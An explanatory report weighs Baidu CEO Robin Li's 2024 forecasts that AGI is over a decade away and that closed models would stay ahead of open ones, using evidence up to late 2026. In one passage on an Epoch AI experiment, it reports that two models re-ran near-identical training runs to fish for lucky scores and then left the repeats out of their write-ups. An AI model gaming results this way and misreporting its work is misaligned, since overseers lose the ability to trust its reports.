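# Robin Li's 2024 claims that AGI is more than ten years away and that closed models will stay ahead

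## What did Robin Li say in 2024, and where?

Robin Li (李彦宏) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine. On 16 April 2024, at Baidu's Create developer conference in Shenzhen, he said that open AI models, which anyone can download and run, would fall further behind the closed models that companies such as Baidu and OpenAI keep on their own servers. On 22 May, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI as smart as a human, was more than ten years away.

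Li founded Baidu in 2000, and for most of its history search was its main business. According to Wang and Yu's *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), many people thought by early 2023 that the company was losing ground to its larger Chinese rivals in video, gaming and social media. On 16 March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Baidu presented a similar chatbot, ERNIE Bot (Sun, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.*, 2024). A World Governments Summit press release, *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025), calls it China's first public application of this type, although according to Yicai Global it was not released to the general public until August 2023.

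ERNIE (Wenxin, 文心) is also the name of the family of models that the chatbot runs on. Baidu claimed more than 100 million users for ERNIE Bot by the end of 2023, according to Fortune (2025), and more than 200 million by April 2024, according to China Daily (2024). In October 2023 Li said that the newest version, ERNIE 4.0, had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). Baidu sold access to ERNIE, a closed model, so Li had a commercial interest in what he said about open models.

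### AGI, open models and closed models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers build applications on. Training sets its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers reach the model through an app or a paid interface, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off. The developer of an open model publishes the weights. Anyone can then adapt the model and run it, but they have to find their own machines. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* (Liu, 2024) gives the standard examples from April 2024, which were GPT-4 and ERNIE for closed models and Llama 2, from Facebook's owner Meta, for open models.

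Li and most journalists use the term "open source", which in software means that the source code is public and anyone may change and reuse it. Few AI models are open to that degree. *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (on open and closed technology models in the age of AI), an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists Llama 2, Llama 3 and the French model Mistral 7B as open models whose training data remain closed. Licences can also restrict use. Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission to use Llama 2 (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Li's claim was about models with downloadable weights, even if their makers kept other parts private or restricted their use.

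AGI refers to AI with the general ability of a person, as opposed to a system that does one thing well, such as translating or playing chess. There is no agreed test for it. Some speakers reserve the term for AI that surpasses people, while others use it for AI that can do most paid work, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term, as Li did.

### The talk at VivaTech

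Li spoke at VivaTech, a large European trade show for start-ups and technology companies. The organisers announced him only two days before the opening, and their notice (VivaTech, 2024) scheduled him for Stage One at 2:40 p.m. on Wednesday 22 May. He talked for thirty minutes with Maurice Lévy, chairman of the supervisory board of the French advertising group Publicis. The closest thing to a company account of the talk is Geospatial World's *‘AI Is Not Improving Fast Enough’, says Baidu CEO*, which appears to be Baidu's own press text. NBC Bay Area's report gives more detail on AGI.

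Both accounts contain the central sentence in nearly the same words. Li said a lot of people were putting AGI two or five years away, but "I think it's more than 10 years away."

Baidu's text moves on at this point, but in the NBC Bay Area report Li goes on to define AGI. He said it means that "a computer or AI can be as smart as a human", or sometimes smarter, but what "we would want" is AI as smart as a human. His threshold is therefore human-level intelligence. The same report opens by attributing a weaker forecast to him, that AI "smarter than humans" is more than ten years away. This is weaker because AI could match people well before it surpassed them. Li's own words should count for more than the paraphrase.

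He then gave two reasons. The most powerful models of the day were "far from that", and nobody knew how to close the gap: "how do you achieve that level of intelligence? We don't know." The second reason matters more, because even a large gap can close quickly if engineers know the method and only have to apply more of it. If they do not know the method, no one can draw up a schedule. But that uncertainty does not support a figure of ten years either, since it leaves room for early dates as well as late ones. Li offered no calculation, though perhaps one should not expect one from half an hour on a conference stage.

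Li did not name the people he disagreed with, but NBC Bay Area contrasted his forecast with those of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk, the head of Tesla, had said earlier in 2024 that AGI would probably arrive by 2026. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in January that it could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", a phrase vague enough that he and Li might not have disagreed by much.

Li complained in Paris that AI was improving too slowly, so his forecast should not be read as a call for caution. He said everyone was shocked at how fast the technology had moved in the past couple of years, "but to me it's still not fast enough". KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* called this a contrarian view. It contrasted Li's view with an October 2023 warning by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AI would develop very fast and with serious downsides,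 and with a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Musk, who had signed the letter, expected AGI soon, so he and Li disagreed about both when AGI would arrive and whether AI development should slow down.

Li wanted AGI sooner for economic reasons. He told Lévy that a country's output is each person's productivity multiplied by the number of people. France has about 80 million people, he said (the true figure is nearer 68 million), but with AI as good as humans it could have the productivity of eight billion. On this view, AI adds workers, so a country's output no longer depends on its birth rate. The argument requires only that AI match humans, which fits the definition of AGI he had given. Li had long held such hopes, according to Geospatial World, which reports that as an undergraduate in Beijing some thirty years earlier he had made a point of taking a graduate course in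 AI because the university had none for undergraduates.

### Applications before models

Most of the conversation in Paris was about products. Li said that American and European companies were competing to build the most advanced foundation model, while China took "more of an application-driven approach", as quoted in *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech* (Fan, 2024). Others might be waiting for GPT-5, but he was more interested in what developers could do with existing language models.

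He had been saying this for at least half a year. In Shenzhen in November 2023 he called the constant redevelopment of foundation models "an enormous waste of social resources", as Confino reported. He compared large models to operating systems. He said phones need only a few operating systems, and that smartphones became valuable because of the apps that companies such as Uber and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, built on top. The AI industry likewise needed a limited number of models and millions of applications, he argued. China had more than 200 models by then, most of them little used. Li repeated the complaint at an event in Beijing in December, Sun reported.

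Baidu had released ERNIE 4.0 a month before the Shenzhen speech. The release and the speech are consistent if Li objected to duplication, but his advice also suited him. If the other Chinese companies stopped building models, their developers would need someone else's, and Baidu was selling one.

The outlook fits Li's AGI forecast well. If human-level AI is more than a decade away and nobody knows how to build it, a company gains little by staking everything on the next model and may gain a good deal by applying current ones. Li did not think this meant giving up on better models. He said in Paris that work on applications can drive innovation in the underlying models.

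Li admitted that the great AI application had yet to appear. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok each had between a few hundred million and a billion daily users, while no product built around AI had reached 100 million, in China or elsewhere. He did not know whether the winning form would be a chatbot, an assistant inside other software or something new. ERNIE Bot's 200 million users did not contradict him, because that figure was a running total rather than a daily count. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) credits ERNIE Bot with 500 million daily users that July, which would contradict him, but the figure is more likely a count of daily requests. Sun gives about 250 million daily users two months later.

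By July Li had also changed his emphasis, saying that "super capable" applications mattered more than "super applications" with huge daily audiences. His examples were a language model that handled express-delivery orders in 19 seconds instead of three minutes, and AI tools that wrote about 30 percent of Baidu's code. He has kept the same general position since. In a January 2026 interview by Campbell (2026) for *TIME*, he contrasted China's attention to applications with an American "Manhattan Project" approach to AGI. At that year's Create conference he again told developers to turn from foundation models to applications, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

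### Open and closed models, April to September 2024

Li discussed open models at least four times in 2024. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024) covers the Create keynote, and Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) gives a translated text of a question session with staff.

- 11 April, internal speech at Baidu: the best foundation models in China and the United States are all closed, in Liu's account.
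- 16 April, Baidu Create, Shenzhen: open models "will increasingly lag behind", as Pandaily quotes him.
- 4 July, World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai: closed models are more powerful than open ones of similar size, Liu reports.
- 11 September (date of the report), question session with Baidu staff: open models have no advantage in commercial use, in Wallstreetcn's text.

These are four different claims. Li's remarks to staff on 11 April described the market at the time. In July he compared open and closed models of the same size, so a large enough open model could beat a closed one without refuting his claim. Only the sentence from Create is plainly a forecast about open models as a group, and Li set no date for checking it. He said it while pitching Baidu's new tools to developers, just after telling them that small models derived from ERNIE 4.0 did better than open models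 of the same size and cost less to run.

In the text of the September session that Wallstreetcn published, Li says that high scores on public tests do not show that new models have caught up with OpenAI's best, and that the differences between models in general will grow. He expected companies that kept investing for years and knew their users to pull away from those that did not, and he presumably counted Baidu among the former. Sun writes that Li predicted a widening gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's, but in the published text Li does not divide the models by country.

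### Did he date AGI anywhere else in 2024?

Li appears to have estimated when AGI would arrive only once in 2024, in the VivaTech talk. In September he told staff that AI would pass through three stages: an assistant whose work a human checks, then an agent that uses tools with some independence, and finally an "AI Worker" able to do mental and physical work as a person does. The last stage is close to AGI as he had defined it in Paris, but he did not say when it would come, only that present models were still very far from the ideal.

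Li also gave a span of 10 to 30 years at a *Harvard Business Review* conference in October 2024, but reports differ on what it referred to. Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst* reported it as the time until AI is smarter than humans, which would echo what he had said in Paris. Ukrainska Pravda's *Baidu CEO says 99% of AI startups will disappear in the future* (2024) and TechSpot reported it as the time until AI displaces people at work. The employment reading is better because it has more support and fits the accompanying warning that companies, governments and ordinary people should prepare for the change. A forecast of job losses doesn't give a date for AGI, since software can take over many jobs without matching people in general, and employers may be slow to adopt software that does match them.

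At the same conference, Li said that the accuracy of chatbots' answers, a notorious weakness in 2023, had "pretty much been solved" over the previous eighteen months. He still thought human-level AI was more than a decade away.

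## How does the ten-year AGI forecast look now?

Li's forecast is still open in December 2026, but it looks weaker than when he made it. In two and a half years, AI has come closer to human ability than most forecasters expected, and the forecast has more than seven years left. The best evidence for Li's view is that models are still worse than skilled people at work that can't be graded automatically, such as choosing a research question.

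### What would settle it

"More than 10 years" sets only an earliest date. Li was wrong if AI as smart as a human arrives before 22 May 2034 and right if it doesn't, so his forecast can't be confirmed until then. The forecasts he was disputing can be checked sooner. The two-year forecasts people made in May 2024 ended in May 2026, and the five-year ones run until May 2029.

The forecast is hard to judge because "as smart as a human" doesn't specify a test. On a loose reading, AI qualifies once it does as well as an ordinary educated person on most questions and computer tasks. The best models of late 2026 arguably do that already, in which case the forecast failed in under three years. On a strict reading, AI must be able to do any mental work that a capable person can, including work where it has to judge for itself whether the result is any good, and no model can do this yet.

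The strict reading fits Li's argument better. He wanted AGI because it would give France the productivity of eight billion people, which requires AI that can take a worker's place. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far AI still has to go. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a person's. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand his own job over to AI, it failed every task.

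### Evidence that 2034 is too late

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, not the model. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR updated the figures in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, before the end of 2028.

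That extrapolation is shaky. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) points out that the test set had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR's newer set has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are also estimates.

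METR's curve may also be an uneven measure of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of the curve than on the recent part. Horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that length difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time.

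Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, and it does not depend on human times. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These results cover one company's models on one set of code, and the faster rate is based on less than a year of data. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the known methods were reaching their limits.

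The results in mathematics are easier to interpret. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who had predicted this, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

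Almost no person could produce these proofs, but they do not refute Li. AI has overtaken nearly everyone in mathematics but falls short of competent professionals in other fields, whereas Li's phrase treats intelligence as a single scale on which AI will one day match people. The proofs do show that an expert consensus about distant dates can be very unreliable, since this one was wrong by almost three decades and the error became clear in less than two years.

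Todd also scored forecasts about the previous eighteen months, including his own. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the speed of progress. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached an annual rate of $100 billion in July.

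Most of those forecasts concern test scores and sales, which are easy to count. Todd writes that forecasters who expected little effect on total output or employment by now were right. Output and employment bear more closely on whether AI can replace a worker. Todd's results are a reason to forecast AGI sooner, but they don't show how much sooner.

Some people have shortened their forecasts a great deal. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. If he is right, Li's forecast is wrong by at least four years on any reading.

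In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company will be able to do without human researchers and lose nothing by it. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. METR gave a wide range for the current rate, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

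### Evidence for a longer wait

If AI could do AI research by itself, progress might speed up enough for AGI to arrive before 2030. Epoch AI tested whether it can in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The experiment asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to each invent a new way of improving a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

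Neither model came close to the human method's gain. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but Sol's technique slowed training, and at equal running times the figure dropped to 15 percent. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until a run scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

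Newer models did better but still failed to match the human paper, even though their training data probably included it. Having the idea was evidently only part of the problem. The experiment covers only one task, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. It is good evidence that AI could not run AI research in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about 2030.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a more general reason for doubt. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks with a checkable answer, which may make full automation look nearer than it is. In their own trials, AI agents wrote complete research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do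 open-ended AI research* draws the same conclusion from two case studies.

METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap may not last. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this type, so the speed of improvement is hard to estimate.

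Estimates of what models can do are lower still when they are based on everyday work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that came up in their own research. He estimated that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Differences in how the companies define and time a task may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Models that become unreliable on tasks longer than about a quarter of an hour are still some way from Li's AGI.

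The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Full automation is probably harder to reach than AI as smart as a human, since it also takes robots and employers willing to change. Erdil could therefore be right about 2040 even if AGI arrives by 2034, which would prove Li wrong. Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029.

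### Do Li's reasons still hold?

Li's first reason was that the most powerful models were far from human intelligence. That was fair in May 2024. In December 2026 it holds only for some kinds of work, and for fewer of them over time.

His second reason was that nobody knew how to reach that level, and this holds up better than the proofs and test scores suggest. Developers now have a method, reinforcement learning, that works very well where a computer can check the answer. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's report notes that this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Nobody has yet demonstrated an equally good method for judgment. Skill at checkable tasks may carry over to judgment, or AI may help find the missing method.

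The evidence since 2024 favours an earlier date for AGI than Li's. On the strict reading he could still be right, but only if progress on open-ended work stays slow for another seven years. That is possible but no longer the default expectation.

His side remark in Paris that no AI product had 100 million daily users is out of date. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Even if each person used it only one day a week, it would average more than 114 million daily users. The winning product was a chatbot, which Li had not been sure would happen.

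### The forecast in China, and what Li has said since

Chinese business media reported the forecast without much emphasis. The headline on Futu, a brokerage's news service, mentioned applications first and the ten-year wait for AGI second, and Fan also opened the China Daily report with applications. This was reasonable, because Li was talking mainly about products.

Other Chinese founders were less sure that AGI was so far off. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌) that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. He said people inside DeepSeek disagreed about the route. Liang shared Li's uncertainty about the method, but he gave a wide range of dates, which was more sensible. He was also betting on mathematics and code, because their results can be checked, as in Go, and AI might reach a high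 level in them by teaching itself. Much of the progress of the next two years came from those fields.

On 12 November 2024, in a round-table conversation after Baidu's annual conference, Li compared AI to a new industrial revolution that would rebuild society over thirty to fifty years. This does not lengthen his AGI forecast, because human-level AI could arrive early in that period, just as engineers had made electric power work decades before factories finished reorganising around it. In February 2025 he told the World Governments Summit that "innovation cannot be planned" and that nobody knows when or where it will come. That reasoning counts against giving any date for AGI, including his own.

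By 2026 Li described AGI mostly as an American preoccupation, as in his January interview with Campbell, though he granted there that both countries worry about lost jobs and AI's energy use. At Baidu's Create conference later that year, he spoke about "self-evolution". TechNode (2026) reports his prediction that agents will learn from their surroundings, check their own results and correct their mistakes, and so need much less human help. He expected that more than 10 billion agents would eventually be working each day, and gave no date for AGI.

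In September 2024 Li had described the "AI Worker" as a distant goal, but in that 2026 speech he said that chatbots were already turning into digital workers. He does not appear to have repeated the ten-year figure after 2024, or to have ever withdrawn it.

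## Why did he expect closed models to stay ahead, and how did China's AI industry answer?

Li argued in much more detail for his prediction that closed models would stay ahead of open ones than for his AGI forecast. Between April and September 2024 he gave five reasons. Selling access brings in money for chips and staff. A strong closed model can be cut down into better small ones. A company with many customers keeps its chips busy. A community can't improve a downloaded model the way programmers improve Linux. And test scores make models look closer to each other than they are.

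These were mostly fair points about the 2024 market, but they are much weaker evidence that the gap would grow. Some of his critics in China accepted several of them but questioned whether most customers needed the best model.

Baidu had a large financial interest in closed models staying ahead. In the last quarter of 2024, its advertising revenue fell 7 percent while revenue from its AI cloud business grew 26 percent, according to Li Dan (2025) of the Chinese business news site TMTPost. Revenue related to generative AI nearly tripled over the year. A free model as good as ERNIE would have threatened that growth. This interest is a reason to check Robin Li's arguments, not to dismiss them, and his critics had commercial interests too.

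### Money for chips and talent

"Being closed source allows us to make money," Li told staff in April, in TechNode's translation, and he said only a company that makes money can attract computing power and talent. In his account, customers pay for a good model, and the company spends the money on chips and researchers to make the next model better. A developer that gives its model away never gets the revenue to start this cycle.

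But the money doesn't have to come from selling the model. Meta paid for Llama out of its advertising business, and Baidu still depended heavily on advertising. Start-ups with closed models also relied on investors. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, raised nearly 2 billion yuan in 2023 and more than $1 billion in a single round in February 2024, according to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, a collection of translated interviews from 2024.

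Alibaba had another way to pay for open models. Anyone who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and Alibaba rents out chips. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) covers this strategy, though the details here come from a machine-written digest of the article. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, said the company wanted to build an open ecosystem rather than keep its models to itself. Alibaba's ModelScope site offered more than 4,000 models and had 4.4 million developers. Chen Ran, formerly of the Chinese business of the software company GitLab, had founded OpenCSG, which provides tools for open models and runs a market in computing power. OpenCSG had signed up more than 500,000 users in about four months.

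Talent does not necessarily go to closed models either. The Chinese Academy of Sciences article on open and closed models, *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, quotes a January 2025 piece in *Nature* as saying that excellent open models attract more and more top people.

Part of Li's argument still holds. Open models depend on someone to fund them, and a company that releases one to advertise something else may stop once the next model costs more than the advertising is worth. This dependence is a weakness, but open models fall behind only if their funders stop paying.

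Li said Baidu kept ERNIE closed because it expected several open models to be on the market anyway, so one more from Baidu would make little difference. *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, a post by the forum user tidb狂热爱好者, reproduces a report of his April speech by the news site Kuai Technology, in which he recalls an intense debate inside Baidu when ERNIE Bot came out. His reasoning doesn't depend on open models being weak. It is a sensible reason for one company to stay closed, but it assumes there will be plenty of open models.

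### Small models cut down from large ones

Li based his forecast that open models "will increasingly lag behind" on distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model usually performs better than one of the same size trained from scratch. As evidence, Li cited the small models that Baidu had cut down from ERNIE 4.0. He reasoned that since the strongest large models were closed, the best small ones would be too.

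Distillation passes an existing lead on to smaller models. If the best large model is closed, its owner can make the best small models, but the owner of a large open model can distill it just as well, and so can anyone who downloads it. A rival can also use distillation against the leader by paying for access to a closed model and training an open one on its answers, although closed companies usually forbid this in their terms of use. For open models to lag "increasingly", the gap between the large models would have to grow, which Li did not show at Create.

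Liu reports that in July, when Li compared models of the same size, he also said that an open model needs more parameters to catch up with a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. This is roughly true of a model that uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), but a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of them for each token. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, had pointed out in February that this design lets developers add parameters without adding computation. Li knew about the design, which Pandaily lists among three directions he recommended to developers at Create. A larger open model of this kind takes up more memory, but it need not be slower.

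Li used novel writing as a practical example. According to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), he said that the share of usable, good-quality text rose greatly as Baidu moved from an open model to a light one and then to ERNIE 4.0. The last step replaced a small model with Baidu's flagship, so the improvement may have come more from the model's size than from its being closed.

### Keeping the chips busy

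By September Li was relying mainly on an argument about running costs. He told staff that free software really was cheap with Linux, because people had already paid for the computer. A language model uses expensive chips every time it answers, and the publishers of open models don't supply them. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 and a critic of Li's, agreed about the running costs. In TMTPost's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*, he calls it reasonable for model companies to charge by the token, because each answer costs them something.

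Li's answer to the cost was that Baidu's customers all shared the same machines, which he said were busy more than 90 percent of the time. A company running its own copy of an open model might leave its chips idle for most of the day. He said ERNIE handled more than a trillion tokens a day. Wallstreetcn's English text also gives a figure of 6 billion calls a day, probably a mistranslation of 600 million, since Li had said 500 million in July.

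Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second while it is working, or 3.6 million in a fully busy hour. At 90 percent utilisation it produces 3.24 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.62. At 10 percent it produces 360,000, so a million tokens cost about $5.56, nine times as much.

Customers pay the owner's price, though, not its cost. If the owner of the closed model in this example charged $3 per million tokens, a company's private copy would be cheaper if it was busy more than about 19 percent of the time. A bank that runs documents through a model all night could easily keep it that busy, but a small firm whose staff ask a few questions a day could not.

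A larger gap in the argument is that Li compared a shared closed model with a private open one, although an open model can be shared too. A hosting company can download the weights, serve thousands of customers from the same chips and reach 90 percent utilisation, at which point its tokens also cost $0.62 per million. Several hosts can offer the same open model and undercut one another, whereas customers who want a closed model have to accept its owner's terms. Baidu's own development platform offered open models alongside ERNIE, according to Caixin's digest. Li also said, correctly, that customers of a closed model share the cost of research and development, but a host's customers pay none of it, which makes the open model cheaper for them.

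His argument is stronger for companies that alter a model. In July he warned that when a company retrains an open model on its own data, it creates a "standalone" version that can't share computing power with others and gets none of the later improvements to the original. Hosts can reduce the computing problem by storing each customer's changes as a small add-on to one shared model. Missing out on improvements is harder to avoid, because the company may have to repeat the retraining whenever a better model comes out.

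Some developers had reasons to run their own copy anyway. Xue Dong, an associate professor at East China University of Science and Technology, led a team that built MindChat, a chatbot offering psychological assessment and support. The team considered closed models but chose open ones from Alibaba, the start-up Baichuan and a group including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because of cost and data privacy. Caixin's digest also mentions that developers worried about relying on Baidu's tools because it was unclear who would own the data and whether access would continue, and a lower price per token would not resolve either concern.

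### Weights are not source code

Li thought the phrase "open source" misled people. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the code, fix it and submit the fix, which improves Linux for everyone. But nobody can tell why a language model answers as it does by reading its parameters. Li said in July that people who download a model get "a bunch of parameters" without knowing what data went into them or in what proportions. They still have to fine-tune the model and make it safe. Liu quotes him telling staff in April that even Llama was mainly Meta's work and "not a co-developed product".

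Li said in April that open models did not fit the Chinese proverb "when everyone gathers firewood, the flames rise high", according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*, which carries the Chinese headline 大模型开源意义不大, "there is little point in open-sourcing large models". 周, 史 and colleagues (2024), reporting for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, used the same proverb to describe a dispute at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July over whether companies should develop models separately or pool their efforts.

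Fu Sheng, head of the app company Cheetah Mobile, spoke at the same conference and disagreed with Li. TMTPost quotes him as saying that "many hands make light work" even when the code isn't open. He argued that the researchers and small companies using an open model form a huge feedback network, "like an army of ants".

Li was right that nobody can send Meta a correction to a few of Llama's parameters. Fu meant a looser kind of help, in which users find a model's weaknesses and its developer uses those findings to make the next one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences article makes a stronger claim, that a community can quickly find and repair an open model's flaws. But it bases this on the code, parameters and training process all being open, and most "open" models come with much less than that.

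If Li was entirely right here, open models would lack an advantage that Linux had, but this would not put them at a disadvantage to closed models, because a company building either kind by itself works in the same way.

Yang Zhilin made a better version of the argument. A company that runs its own service can learn from everything its users do, an advantage the developer of an open model lacks when people run the model on other machines. He thought this was why Midjourney, a closed image generator, had pulled ahead of Stable Diffusion, an open one. But he added that for language models, a bigger base model still mattered far more than user data.

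### Test scores and good-enough models

In the September question session, someone suggested to Li that open models were closing the gap. He had just explained why he distrusted the test scores behind such claims. He said developers guess the test questions and prepare their models for them, so the models do better on the tests than in actual use. Li said he did not let his own engineers compete for rankings. A single score also leaves out differences in speed and cost.

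Others shared this suspicion, including Yang, who said in February that it was very easy to match GPT-4 in the rankings but hard to match its real performance. But closed models can be tuned to tests too, and Li himself announced in 2023 that ERNIE 4.0 was as good as GPT-4. If scores are too unreliable to show that the gap has narrowed, they can't show that it is widening either, and Li offered no other measurement. He expected companies that kept investing to pull away from the rest, but those companies could also publish their models' weights.

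Li wanted people to judge models by actual use. Caixin reported one such case, though one designer's experience doesn't settle much. Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, considered closed models too expensive and too risky. At the end of 2023 he launched his system on Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and found it as accurate as the closed alternatives.

Li also said in September that a lead of only six months would be enough to win, and that the leader might take 70 percent of the market and a competitor 20 percent or even 10. This is a more modest claim than the one he made at Create, since it requires only a small, steady lead. It assumes that customers will move to whichever model is slightly better.

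Fu Sheng thought most companies didn't need to pay for closed models. He called doing so a "stupid tax", a Chinese expression for money that people waste through gullibility. Some companies, he said, were spending millions a year on a showpiece that their employees couldn't use. He granted that closed models might be slightly better, because more money and people went into them, and that open models had not overtaken GPT-4 in overall ability. But he considered open models good enough for many of his clients' tasks. His company, Cheetah Mobile, was becoming a supplier of custom AI applications for businesses, so he had a commercial interest in free models, as Li did in paid ones. He also believed, wrongly, that progress at the frontier was slowing, which would give small open models more time.

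Li replied that a company in a fierce market must be more efficient than its competitors, and so should buy the most efficient model. Whether it should depends on the work. In Li's example of express delivery, the model handled more than 90 percent of after-sales problems. Once a model can do that reliably, better reasoning is of little extra use to the courier company, though a software company might pay for it.

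### Who agreed with Li?

Zhou Hongyi gave the bluntest reply. At the Harvard College China Forum in April, he called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense", and Caixin reports that many people took this as an answer to Li. In July he said that AI models should not become a way for a few companies to make money. Zhou's company, 360, mainly used other companies' models. Its new AI assistant let people choose among models from 15 suppliers, including Baidu, so 360 stood to gain if models were cheap and plentiful. He also made 360's own security models "free", meaning that customers got them with the company's standard paid products.

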